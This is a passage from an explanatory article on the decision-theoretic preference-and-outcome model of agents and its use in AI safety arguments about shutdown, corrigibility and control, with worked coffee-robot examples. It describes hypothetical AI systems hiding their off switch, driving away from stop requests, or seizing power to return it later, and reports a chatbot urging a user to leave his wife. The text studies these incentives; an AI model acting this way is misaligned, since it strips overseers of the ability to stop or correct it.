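# The preference-and-outcome model of agency in AI safety arguments about controllability

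## What is the preference-and-outcome model of an agent?

The preference-and-outcome model describes an agent as something that ranks possible outcomes and picks the action it expects to lead to the best ones. It comes from decision theory, the branch of philosophy and economics that studies choice. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted it to describe what an intelligent machine does, and since the 2000s writers on AI safety have used it to argue about whether humans could control machines more capable than themselves. Many of these arguments start with a machine that prefers some outcomes to others and conclude that it will resist its operators or that nobody can control it. Readers can easily lose track of how much of that conclusion comes from the model and how much from assumptions that writers add.

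In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses "agent" to mean anything that perceives and acts, including thermostats and nations.

### The parts

In the preference-and-outcome model, a robot that has to fetch coffee from the kitchen has several possible actions, such as taking one route or another, and each action may lead to various outcomes. The robot has beliefs about how probable each outcome is given each action, and preferences among the outcomes. Its rule of choice is to take the action whose expected results it ranks highest.

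In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) defines the same parts more exactly. At each time step, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. The state and action together determine the probability of every possible next state. A full sequence of states and actions is a history, which Thornley calls a "trajectory". In general, an outcome is whatever the agent's preferences rank. It may be a state at a single time, such as coffee on the desk at nine o'clock, or a whole history, in which case the agent may also care how the coffee got there.

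For each action, the agent's beliefs assign a probability to each outcome it considers possible. Decision theorists call such a set of outcomes and probabilities a lottery, so choosing an action amounts to choosing a lottery. The probabilities reflect what the agent believes, even if it is mistaken. The model fits a robot that heads for the kitchen door because it wrongly believes the door is open just as well as it fits a robot with better information.

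The agent's preferences rank the lotteries. In Thornley's version, the agent prefers one action to another exactly when it prefers the lottery it expects from the first to the lottery it expects from the second. It never takes an action when it prefers another available action. These conditions don't determine what the agent does when it doesn't prefer any single action to all the others. Since an agent usually acts many times, it often helps to describe its policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation it could face.

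The model assumes very little about an agent. It doesn't require the agent to care about itself, people, or any other particular thing.

### Preference, indifference and gaps

The basic relation is weak preference, which means that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. If it also ranks Y at least as high as X, it is indifferent between them. If it does not, it strictly prefers X. The agent may also rank neither at least as high as the other, which Thornley calls a preferential gap.

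Someone who has no preference between two options is indifferent if a small improvement to either option would make them prefer it, and has a gap if it would not. A person who is indifferent between two ten-pound notes will take whichever one comes with an extra penny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a different pair of options: a programme that teaches two more people to read and one that lets two more people live to sixty. Someone may have no preference between these programmes, and still have none after the reading programme becomes a penny cheaper, because they have a gap.

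An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it ranks one above the other or counts them exactly equal. They are transitive if, whenever it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it also ranks A at least as high as C. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives an example of intransitive preferences. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis drives in circles, wasting time and energy without ending up any better off by their own standards.

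Whether a capable agent must have complete and transitive preferences is a separate and contested question. The answer depends partly on what "preference" means. If an agent's preferences are its choices, they are automatically complete, since the agent has to choose something. But if they are judgements about which option is better, it seems quite ordinary for an agent to have no judgement about some pairs of options.

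### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences. The simplest kind captures only the order, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For a finite set of outcomes, such a function exists if and only if the agent's preferences over them are complete and transitive.

Comparing lotteries by their averages requires knowing how far apart the outcomes are, not just their order. Suppose one lottery gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second lottery's average to 5, which makes it the higher of the two.

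Lotteries can be used to measure the utility of an outcome. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We then offer them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until they are indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If they become indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. We can give Amsterdam a utility of 0, Bangkok 0.75 and Cardiff 1, but 1, 4 and 5 would do equally well, because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

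In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason, based on preferences alone, for an agent to care about expected utility. They set four conditions on an agent's preferences over lotteries. Two are completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, then replacing A with B inside a larger lottery, and changing nothing else, never makes that lottery worse. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

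The result concerns how an observer can represent an agent's preferences, and the agent itself need not calculate or store utilities. It doesn't restrict which outcomes the agent prefers. It also takes the probabilities as given, which fits casino games better than situations where the agent must estimate them, such as a mountaineer judging the weather. In 1954, Leonard Savage addressed this limitation with a longer list of conditions under which an agent's preferences determine both a utility function and a probability function that represents its beliefs. Philosophers still disagree about whether all rational preferences fit this model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk as the main difficulties.

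### A worked example

Back to the robot. It values a delivered coffee at 10 and a broken vase at −20, and the two values simply add. Route A delivers the coffee with probability 0.9 but breaks the vase with probability 0.2. Route B delivers with probability 0.7 and breaks nothing. If the fate of the vase has no bearing on whether the coffee arrives, the two lotteries look like this:

| Outcome | Utility | Probability on route A | Probability on route B |
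|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, vase whole | 10 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Coffee, vase broken | −10 | 0.18 | 0 |
| No coffee, vase whole | 0 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| No coffee, vase broken | −20 | 0.02 | 0 |

Route A has an expected utility of 7.2 − 1.8 + 0 − 0.4 = 5, and route B has 7, so the robot takes B. If its preferences rank outcomes by coffee alone, route A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and route B is still worth 7, so the robot takes A. Its beliefs and rule of choice are the same in both cases, and only the outcomes it ranks have changed. The size of the vase penalty also matters. With a penalty of 10 instead of 20, the routes tie at 7, and with any smaller penalty the robot takes A.

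If the owner sometimes puts the vase away, the robot does best with a policy that depends on where the vase is. It takes A when the vase is in the cupboard, because A then scores 9 and B scores 7, and it takes B when the vase is out.

The coffee-only robot gives the vase no weight and breaks it one time in five. This is a mild case of a general problem that Russell (2014) describes in *Of myths and moonshine*: when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a system, an optimiser will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

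### How AI researchers came to use the model

Russell traces the idea back to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end for granted. In 1662, Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty by proposing that people should maximise the expected value of the outcome. Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility in 1738, and von Neumann and Morgenstern later gave the theory an axiomatic basis. When AI started as a field in the 1940s and 1950s, it needed a definition of intelligence. A few early researchers tried to imitate human thought, but the field came to regard a machine as intelligent to the extent that one can expect its actions to achieve its objectives.

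Russell calls the resulting approach to AI the "standard model" and summarizes it as "we define the objectives; and the machine does the rest". For a route-finding program, people supply a cost function and a test for arrival, and the program searches for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that passes the test. For a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, they supply a reward function and a rate at which later rewards count for less, and the system learns a policy to maximize expected reward. Control theory, operations research, statistics and economics all work in much the same way.

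Russell thinks the standard model will not work as a basis for more capable machines, because people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly outside the laboratory. His main present-day example is the software that selects content on social media. Its designers give it the objective of getting clicks, and he argues that it learns to make users more predictable so that it can get their clicks more easily.

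The standard model is narrower than the preference-and-outcome model. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes the standard model as designing systems to optimise "a fixed, known objective", which adds a claim about where the preferences come from and whether they can change. Russell rejects that claim but keeps the preference-and-outcome model. The machine he would build starts out uncertain about what humans prefer, but it still chooses actions by the outcomes it expects.

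Some years earlier, Omohundro had used the model more ambitiously, to predict how advanced AI systems would develop. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published February 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would come to represent their goals as utility functions and approximate rational economic behaviour, whatever their designers intended. His conference talk began with a chess-playing robot because nobody thinks of chess as dangerous. He said that unless its builders took great care, the robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

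In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) separates an agent's intelligence from its final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. So we can't infer a machine's preferences from its intelligence. Bostrom thinks we can still make some predictions, because certain means, such as staying in operation, would serve a wide range of goals.

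### Three claims that people make with the model

Someone who writes that a machine "prefers" coffee to no coffee may be making any of three claims, and the differences between them are important.

The weakest claim is that the machine behaves as if it had the preference, and Thornley claims only this much. His example is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which acts like it knows that rooks are worth more than knights and acts like it wants checkmate. Readers who object to saying that machines want things can add "acts like" to each such statement in his paper without changing his argument.

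A stronger claim is that the machine contains a representation of its preferences, which it uses to make decisions. Omohundro moves from the weak claim to this one. He takes from economics the result that an agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility or else be open to exploitation, and then argues that a self-improving machine will go on to write its utility function down explicitly. He argues that later versions of the machine will modify themselves too, and they can only serve its present goals if those goals are clear. This argument depends on self-modification, so it barely applies to a machine that never rewrites itself, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's work does not support it. Bostrom allows that a highly intelligent system might pursue a goal without containing anything that clearly works like a human belief or desire.

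Russell's standard model includes the claim that designers specified the agent's preferences. This claim can be false while the other claims are true. Bostrom considers a digital copy of a human brain, which would inherit the motives of the original person without any programmer having written them. Machine learning is a more pressing case. Thornley describes deep learning, the method behind the most capable current systems, as an enormous automated process of trial and error whose engineers have little idea what goes on inside the result. One of his examples is a chatbot that declared its love for a user and urged him to leave his wife, which its developers had not asked it to do. Developers choose a training signal, but the trained system may not act as if it values that signal. Thornley therefore leaves the reward function out of his framework and models the agent as it is after training.

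The three claims support different uses of the model. The as-if claim is enough to predict what a machine will do, provided that it still holds in new situations. Editing a machine's preferences directly would require finding a representation of them. People can learn the preferences from the design before the machine runs only if the designers fixed them.

### What it would mean to control such an agent

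"Control", like "preference", is imprecise. People may mean the ability to set the agent's objective, to override its actions, or to keep the results within bounds they have chosen. The owner of the coffee robot controls its objective if she can decide how much weight it puts on the vase. She controls its actions if she can stop it while it is driving. She can control the result for the vase by locking it in a cupboard, whatever the robot prefers and whichever way it drives.

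The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote about both objectives and overrides decades before the present debate. In a passage quoted in an article by Russell in Scientific American, he warned that if people cannot efficiently interfere with a machine, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His essay *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* also gives a reason why people might be unable to override a machine, regardless of what it prefers. Humans react slowly, so a car may hit the wall before its driver can stop it.

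Thornley's paper concerns one kind of override, the shutdown button. He calls an agent shutdownable if it shuts down when people want it to. A shutdown button would ensure this as long as the button worked, people could press it whenever they wanted, and the agent always responded. He focuses on the button because getting an agent to always do what people want has proved hard and could remain so. He adds that even a well-chosen objective might become outdated if people's wants change. An agent that still serves the old wants may be difficult to redirect, so a button would be useful in that case too.

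### From preference to resistance

The coffee robot now has an off switch. It has chosen route B, which is worth 7 if the robot keeps running, and it values being off at 0. It believes its owner will press the switch with probability 0.5, or 0.1 if the robot hides it. Leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, and hiding it has an expected value of 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, so the robot hides it. It would still do so if hiding the switch had a drawback that reduced the 6.3 by less than 2.8.

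This is the core of the inference from "it prefers some outcomes" to "it will resist us". Spelled out, it needs four things:

- The agent prefers outcomes in which it keeps running to outcomes in which people stop it.
- It believes that some action open to it would make stopping less likely.
- That action costs it less than it stands to gain.
- It chooses actions by the outcomes it expects.

Only the last of these belongs to the bare model. The example introduced the preference for running by setting the value of being off to 0. If the robot also valued being off at 7, it would gain nothing by hiding the switch. Safety writers usually derive that preference from the agent's other goals. In Russell's version in Scientific American, which is also about coffee, a robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it can't fetch coffee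 when it is switched off.

The beliefs and the available actions are also extra assumptions, and one objection to Omohundro targets them. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay from Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, argues that a program's goals have meaning only within the search space for which people defined them. A chess program searches over chess positions, and unplugging is not a move in chess, so no amount of computing power would lead the program to guard its plug. This seems right for such programs, and Thornley agrees in the case of MuZero. It presumably does not represent the possibility that people could shut it down and has no way to prevent them, so whether it shuts down depends only on them. The objection weakens as the search space grows. Thornley is worried about agents that understand the wider world and have web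 browsers, robot limbs and ways of talking to people, and the actions of such agents can affect the off switch.

Even if an agent will resist us, it is beyond our control only if the resistance works. Whether it works depends on how the agent's abilities compare with those of the people around it, and the preference-and-outcome model contains no measure of either. Russell quotes Alan Turing's 1951 guess that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". If Turing was right, a preference for staying on could be enough to make people lose control of the agent's actions. But the coffee robot may be bad at hiding the switch, and even if it succeeds, the vase is safe as long as the cupboard stays locked.

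## What has to be counted as an outcome?

The preference-and-outcome model lets an agent's preferences rank either states at a single time or whole histories. The choice matters because, under some options, "this agent maximises expected utility" is true of every possible agent, so it can't be used to argue that an agent will resist control.

### The candidates

An agent that ranks only states is indifferent between two ways of reaching the same state. An agent that ranks histories can care only about what those histories include. If a robot's histories include only the condition of a vase from minute to minute, then the robot knocking the vase over and a cat knocking it over count as the same history. If they also include the robot's own acts, as Thornley's do, the two histories differ, and the robot can prefer not to break vases itself.

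A robot can also compare only outcomes it can represent. Strictly speaking, its preferences rank states or histories of its own model, which might be a floor plan with a mark for the vase. The real kitchen affects its choices only through that model.

### Every policy maximises something

A deterministic policy π assigns exactly one action to each situation, where a situation includes everything that has happened so far. A history is consistent with π if every action in it is the one π assigns at that point. For any such π, we can define a utility function U over histories, with U(h) = 1 if h is consistent with π and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

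An agent that follows π maximises the expected value of U:

1. Suppose the agent follows π. The environment may respond in many ways, some of them random, but the agent's action is always the one that π assigns. So every history that can result is consistent with π.
2. Each of those histories has a utility of 1, so the expected utility of following π is 1, whatever the probabilities are.
3. No history has a utility above 1, so no lottery over histories has an expected utility above 1.
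4. Therefore no policy has a higher expected utility than π.

A policy that departs from π with probability p scores 1 − p. The only other policies that score as high as π are those that differ from it only in situations that never occur.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, used a version of this construction, which he says was not new. His version gives the agent one point for each time step at which it does what π assigns. That works if all runs are equally long, but can fail otherwise. Suppose that π tells a robot to stop when someone asks, that a run lasts ten steps unless the robot stops, and that the request comes once, at step three. Obeying ends the run with 3 points. Ignoring the request loses one point but lets the robot earn seven more, for a total of 9. A function meant to represent an obedient robot would then score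 disobedience higher. Scoring the history as a whole avoids this.

Consider three robots. The owner asks for a stop with probability 0.3, and then the robot acts once. The spinner spins on the spot whatever happens. The obeyer stops if the owner asks and fetches coffee otherwise. The evader drives out of reach if she asks and fetches coffee otherwise. The construction gives each robot its own utility function:

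| History | Spinner's utility | Obeyer's utility | Evader's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request, robot stops | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Request, robot drives away | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Request, robot spins | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No request, robot fetches coffee | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No request, robot spins | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each robot has an expected utility of 1 under its own utility function. The obeyer's policy has an expected utility of only 0.7 under the evader's function, because it loses the point whenever the owner makes a request. So all three robots maximise expected utility, and you can't tell whether a robot will stop if you know only that it does this.

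This doesn't contradict von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Its conditions restrict an agent's preferences over all lotteries, including those it never faces, whereas a policy shows only what the agent does. As Shah points out, the theorem is useful to an agent that already has probabilistic beliefs and a consistent ranking of outcomes. It is of little use when the outcomes are whole histories of the universe and the ranking comes from the agent's behaviour.

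### Shah's use of the result

Shah was answering an argument that starts from coherence arguments, according to which an agent whose preferences break certain rules will end up worse off as a result. A machine much cleverer than us would presumably have fixed any such failure that we could notice, so we should model it as an expected-utility maximiser. Many people think expected-utility maximisers are dangerous, so the machine is dangerous.

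Shah accepts the modelling step but rejects the last one. He argues that the known dangers belong to goal-directed agents, a category he deliberately leaves to intuition. A robot that constantly twitches maximises some utility function, and so does an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A, but neither seems to be pursuing a goal. Adding intelligence doesn't necessarily make an agent goal-directed either, since it could contain an excellent model of the world that plays no part in choosing its actions. Shah agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but that reply relies on facts about what people build, so the conclusion no longer follows from the mathematics alone.

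He treats the claim that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe the same way. Suppose a designer accidentally assigns a utility of 1 instead of 0 to a history in which someone stubs a toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the error has very little effect. The claim is plausible for errors about important matters, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality, but only a small, special group of functions contain such errors.

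Shah hopes that people could build useful systems that are not goal-directed and so avoid the usual problems. The triviality result supports this hope only weakly, because it shows that "maximises expected utility" rules out neither the obeyer nor the evader.

The constructed functions lack predictive power. In a companion post, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One searches for the best move under the rules, and the other looks up its moves in a table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly and the second loses to almost anyone. Attributing a goal to the first program helps us predict what it will do in a new situation. The function U can't do this, because nobody can write it down without already knowing what the agent does in every situation. The prediction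 that a robot will guard its off switch is also about a new situation, so it depends on the robot having a goal in this stronger sense.

### Counting only states

One reply to Shah is that people who call an agent a utility maximiser usually mean that it maximises a utility function over states. Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, illustrates this restriction with an example adapted from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A restaurant customer pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back, over and over. If he cares about which pizza he ends up with, he is wasting his money. But perhaps he doesn't care about pizza and enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen, in which case he is buying cheap entertainment. Counting only the final pizza as an outcome rules out the second interpretation and makes his behaviour a mistake.

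The rule needs further assumptions to do even this much. A utility function that values all states equally makes every policy optimal, so we must also rule out widespread indifference. And the customer never returns to exactly the same state, because he is a little older and remembers the last swap. Richard Ngo (2019) raises both problems in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. To count the two pineapple pizzas as one outcome, we have to group states by the features that people care about, and no theorem shows that an AI system must group them that way. Ngo later added that he was no longer confident in his definitions of state-based and history-based preferences, though he still endorsed the argument in broad terms.

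The restriction also excludes preferences that seem sensible. Ngo's example is an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. The final state of the world may contain no trace of whether anyone read it in year 412.

If the owner's request leaves no trace in the outcome, a utility function over outcomes also can't represent a preference for stopping because she asked. Suppose each morning ends in one of two states: the robot is off and there is no coffee, or the robot is on and the coffee is on the desk. The robot must give the first state a higher utility to prefer stopping when the owner asks, and the second a higher utility to prefer fetching coffee when she doesn't. No utility function can do both. If the two states have equal utility, the obeyer's policy is optimal, but so is the evader's.

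We could rescue the preference by having each request leave a record, such as an entry in a log. The end states then differ, and the robot can rank "off, with a request in the log" above "on, with a request in the log". But the ranking now depends on the log. If the robot deletes the entry and delivers the coffee, the end state is the same as if it had delivered the coffee and no one had made a request, so it has no reason to avoid deleting the entry.

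Adding up utility over the state at each moment is more flexible than scoring only the final state. The robot could lose a point for every moment it keeps moving after being asked to stop, which gives it a reason to stop. But the penalty also gives the robot a reason to prevent such requests if it would rather fetch coffee, so the design would need a further condition about influencing the owner.

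### Counting only simple functions

Another reply still counts histories as outcomes but allows only simple utility functions. This restriction alone doesn't rule out a robot that only spins, because "1 if the robot only ever spins, 0 otherwise" is about as simple as a utility function can be. More generally, any policy with a short description maximizes a utility function whose description is only slightly longer.

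In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez (2019) makes a better proposal, which is to call a system goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by modelling it as an expected-utility maximiser. The twitching robot fails this test because a program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts it perfectly, and is much shorter than a program that models the whole world, works out the effects of each possible twitch and picks the one with the highest utility. Fernandez also gives a version that depends on the observer, in which a system is goal-directed if modelling it as a maximiser is the best way for *you* to predict it. Most of us would predict a chess program by asking which move would win, because working through its code by hand would take far too long.

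Shah replied that this proves too much, because many people's best model of their laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, and they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This seems a good objection to the version that depends on the observer. The shortest-program version avoids it but is hard to use, because no algorithm can find the shortest program in general. Another reader pointed out that applying the test to a proposed AI system would require working out much of what the system does, and by then we could ask directly whether it would deceive us.

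Fernandez's test excludes the spinner, but it is less neutral between the other two robots than the triviality result was. "Coffee on the desk" could be the evader's entire goal, since driving away from someone who wants to stop it may be a good way to deliver coffee later. The obeyer's goal needs an extra term for requests. So anyone who expects capable agents to have the simplest possible goals has some reason to expect evasion.

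That expectation needs its own defence. In a forum discussion, *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments* (2021), one participant suggests that utility theory could make the empirical claim that simple utility functions will tend to explain the behaviour of highly capable agents, but asks what would support this claim and doubts that the usual coherence arguments do. Another objects that plenty of people live by rules of conduct, which are very complicated when expressed as utility functions. If people are capable agents whose goals include rules, a restriction that makes the obeyer an oddity may be a poor guide to what is possible.

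### Byrnes on preferences about future states

Byrnes thinks the choice of outcome is central to whether an AI system could be corrigible. He uses "corrigible" narrowly to mean that people can switch the system off or change its goals, and it doesn't try to stop them. It repairs its off switch if the switch breaks, but it doesn't press the switch itself or talk anyone into pressing it.

He distinguishes preferences over future states from all other preferences. An agent with the first kind judges courses of action by the state of the world after they finish, usually long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. He suspects that an agent with preferences purely over future states can't be corrigible, because "the humans will remain in control" doesn't describe a future state. The closest description of a future state is "the humans will ultimately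 end up in control", and an AI system could achieve that by taking power from people now and returning it much later.

As a remedy, he proposes giving the system both kinds of preference. In his sketch, an AI system rates each plan by how well it fits the idea that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips and how well it fits the idea that humans will remain in control. It then combines the two ratings, perhaps as a weighted average. A plan to rewrite itself to escape control would get a very low rating on human control, so the system would probably reject it.

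The weights matter here, as they did for the vase. Suppose one plan scores 0.6 for paperclips and 1 for human control, and another scores 1 for paperclips and 0.5 for control. With equal weights, the first plan wins by 0.8 to 0.75. With a weight of 0.7 on paperclips and 0.3 on control, the second wins by 0.85 to 0.72, and people lose some control. An agent with preferences about more than future states can value staying under human control, but it may not value it enough to choose the plan that preserves it.

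Byrnes wants to keep preferences about the future because he thinks powerful systems will need them to make long-term plans. He also admits that an agent that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about human control. A reader of *Consequentialism and corrigibility* pointed out that some earlier formal papers on corrigibility had already defined utility over histories rather than future states, and Byrnes accepted the correction. His argument therefore applies to people who expect powerful AI systems to care only about the distant future, and much less to those papers.

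Even a complete history won't always show whether people were in control of an AI system. On a morning when nobody asks the robot to stop, the obeyer and the evader produce the same history, in which the robot fetches coffee, although only the obeyer's owner could have stopped it. Another reader of *Consequentialism & corrigibility* argued on these grounds that being able to turn an AI system off is a counterfactual matter, about what would happen if people wanted to. Control, in the sense of being able to override an agent's actions, is a property of the agent's policy. A utility function over histories can still favour a policy that leaves people in control.

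### Outcomes the agent foresees and effects that just happen

Whatever these preferences rank, they affect the agent's choices only through what it expects to happen. Byrnes's planner rejects a plan to escape control because of where it expects the plan to lead. He concedes that this doesn't fully answer the worry that the system might escape control by accident, because an accident is not part of the plan it rates.

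The coffee-only robot may foresee the broken vase but give it no weight, which the owner can fix by adding the vase penalty. Suppose she has done so, but route B crosses an old cable, and each trip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a fire. The owner has set the value of a fire at −1,000,000, but the robot doesn't know about the cable and gives a fire a probability of zero. It therefore still values route B at 7 and route A at 5, and takes route B, even though its preferences are exactly what the owner wanted. With the correct probability, route B would be worth about 7 − 10 = −3, and the robot would take route A. Setting an even worse value for fires would change nothing, because the robot would still multiply it by zero.

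So controlling an agent's objective doesn't control its effects unless its beliefs are good enough. Defining outcomes as histories instead of states doesn't solve this, since the histories the robot expects contain no fire either. A circuit breaker could still limit the danger, as the locked cupboard did for the vase. One general argument that nobody can control advanced AI relies on side effects like the fire, so it needs a claim about people's ability to detect and contain them. The preference-and-outcome model doesn't provide that claim.

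### When the agent's picture of the world changes

Better beliefs would help with the cable, but learning can cause a different problem. A robot might need to replace its whole model of the house, and its preferences may refer to things that exist only in the old one. Peter de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), where an "ontology" is the agent's model of what the world contains. In his example, an agent that learned classical physics is meant to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers specified by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, in which case it can no longer work out how good a state is.

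Designers could avoid the problem by defining utility over the agent's inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, a theoretical design by Marcus Hutter, does this by maximising the values that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the outside world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

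He proposes translating the preferences instead. U assigns utilities to states of the old model, and a function φ maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over old states. The agent can then value a new state at its expected utility under that distribution. To find φ, he also looks for a translation in the opposite direction, and chooses the pair that makes each model match the other as closely as possible in how actions change the state and what the agent will see.

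De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points, and the best translation it found matched each end to the corresponding end. It matched the new middle position to the second and third old positions with a probability of about one half each. The agent therefore still gives a utility of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would hope.

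With the same figures, an agent that had wanted to stand in the second position from the left would now give that position a utility of 1 and the middle position about 0.5, although nobody chose to make the middle half as good. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says that it isn't computationally practical for large models. The search also found several solutions that no small adjustment could improve, so the translated preferences can depend on which one the agent uses.

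An owner who wants to set her robot's objective also has to set how its terms are translated when the robot's model of the world changes. Suppose the robot prefers to stop when "the owner" says so, and its first model of the house contains one person. It later learns that three people live there and that the radio can also produce voices. The best structural match for "the owner" might be any voice that says stop, or the person who speaks most often. Byrnes faces the same difficulty with "the humans will remain in control", which an AI system would have to learn as an abstract concept and apply in situations unlike any it has met. He suggests that the system could notice when a plan makes the concept hard to apply, and then rate the plan lower or ask a person. He regards making this reliable as an important open problem.

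## What counts as a preference, and can it be read off behaviour?

So far the coffee robot's preferences have been numbers its owner wrote down. But an observer has to infer the preferences of a person or a trained neural network, and how to do that depends on what a preference is.

Suppose the robot delivers coffee every day except Monday, when it skids and spills the cup. It doesn't know that a cleaner waxes the hall on Sundays. Does it prefer spilled coffee on Mondays?

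The robot's behaviour shows a preference if a preference is simply a pattern of choice. The economist Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference takes roughly this approach. It assumes that people choose rationally and derives their preferences from their choices. The robot could have taken another route on Monday, but it took the one that ends in a spill.

If a preference is an internal state that causes choices, then what the robot prefers depends on what is inside it. If it stores a high value for delivered coffee, uses that value to pick a route, and has a false belief about the floor, then it prefers delivered coffee but fails to get it.

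The philosopher Daniel Dennett ties preferences to prediction, an approach he calls the intentional stance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as the view that we are justified in crediting a system with goals when doing so is useful for predicting its behaviour. Someone who thinks the robot wants coffee on the desk but doesn't know about the wax will predict that it changes route once it finds out, while someone who thinks it wants spills on Mondays will predict that it keeps driving over the wax. On this view, if the robot changes route, the first description is better, regardless of how the robot works internally.

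In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses a simpler working test, counting an agent as having goals if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a machine ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, ice cream is presumably among its goals. We could start the coffee robot in the garage, the attic and the garden, and see whether coffee reaches the desk each time. A robot that only replays one fixed set of movements would fail.

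Armstrong calls this definition somewhat informal, and it is too broad. A marble reaches the bottom of a bowl from anywhere on the rim, but few people would say it has a goal. Whether a system meets the definition also depends on which outcomes count as similar. A robot that stops when its owner asks, and otherwise fetches coffee, can end up in either of two very different states. It meets the definition only if we describe both as "the owner got what she asked for".

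### Opposite preferences, same behaviour

Behaviour alone isn't enough to determine an agent's preferences, however much of it we observe. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function, which scores each action in each state, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. They were thinking of people, because a machine that serves people may have to learn what they want by watching them, but the argument works for any agent.

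Suppose the robot's owner chooses between coffee and tea every morning and always takes coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Picks coffee whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Coffee |

A helpful machine that acts on the first explanation will bring her coffee. If it acts on the second, it will bring her tea and perhaps hide the coffee.

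The second explanation reverses both the planner and the rewards in the first, and any explanation can be reversed this way. Write p(R) for the policy that planner p produces from reward function R, and define the opposite planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). If we also reverse the rewards, the minus signs cancel, so (−p)(−R) = p(R). A rational planner with reward function R and an anti-rational planner with reward function −R therefore produce the same behaviour in every situation.

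This problem is worse than the familiar difficulties in learning a reward function from behaviour. Observers can't determine the zero or the unit of the rewards, but these are arbitrary, as they are for utility. Observers may also have seen the agent in too few situations, but if they know that it is rational, they can fix that by watching it in more environments. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so further observation wouldn't help. They also apply an earlier theorem about regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one available. The theorem implies that whatever policy the helper adopts, its regret will be at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

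A natural reply is that we should prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward function, and argue that this favours the wrong explanations:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can get the policy by running one on the other, which takes very little extra code. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
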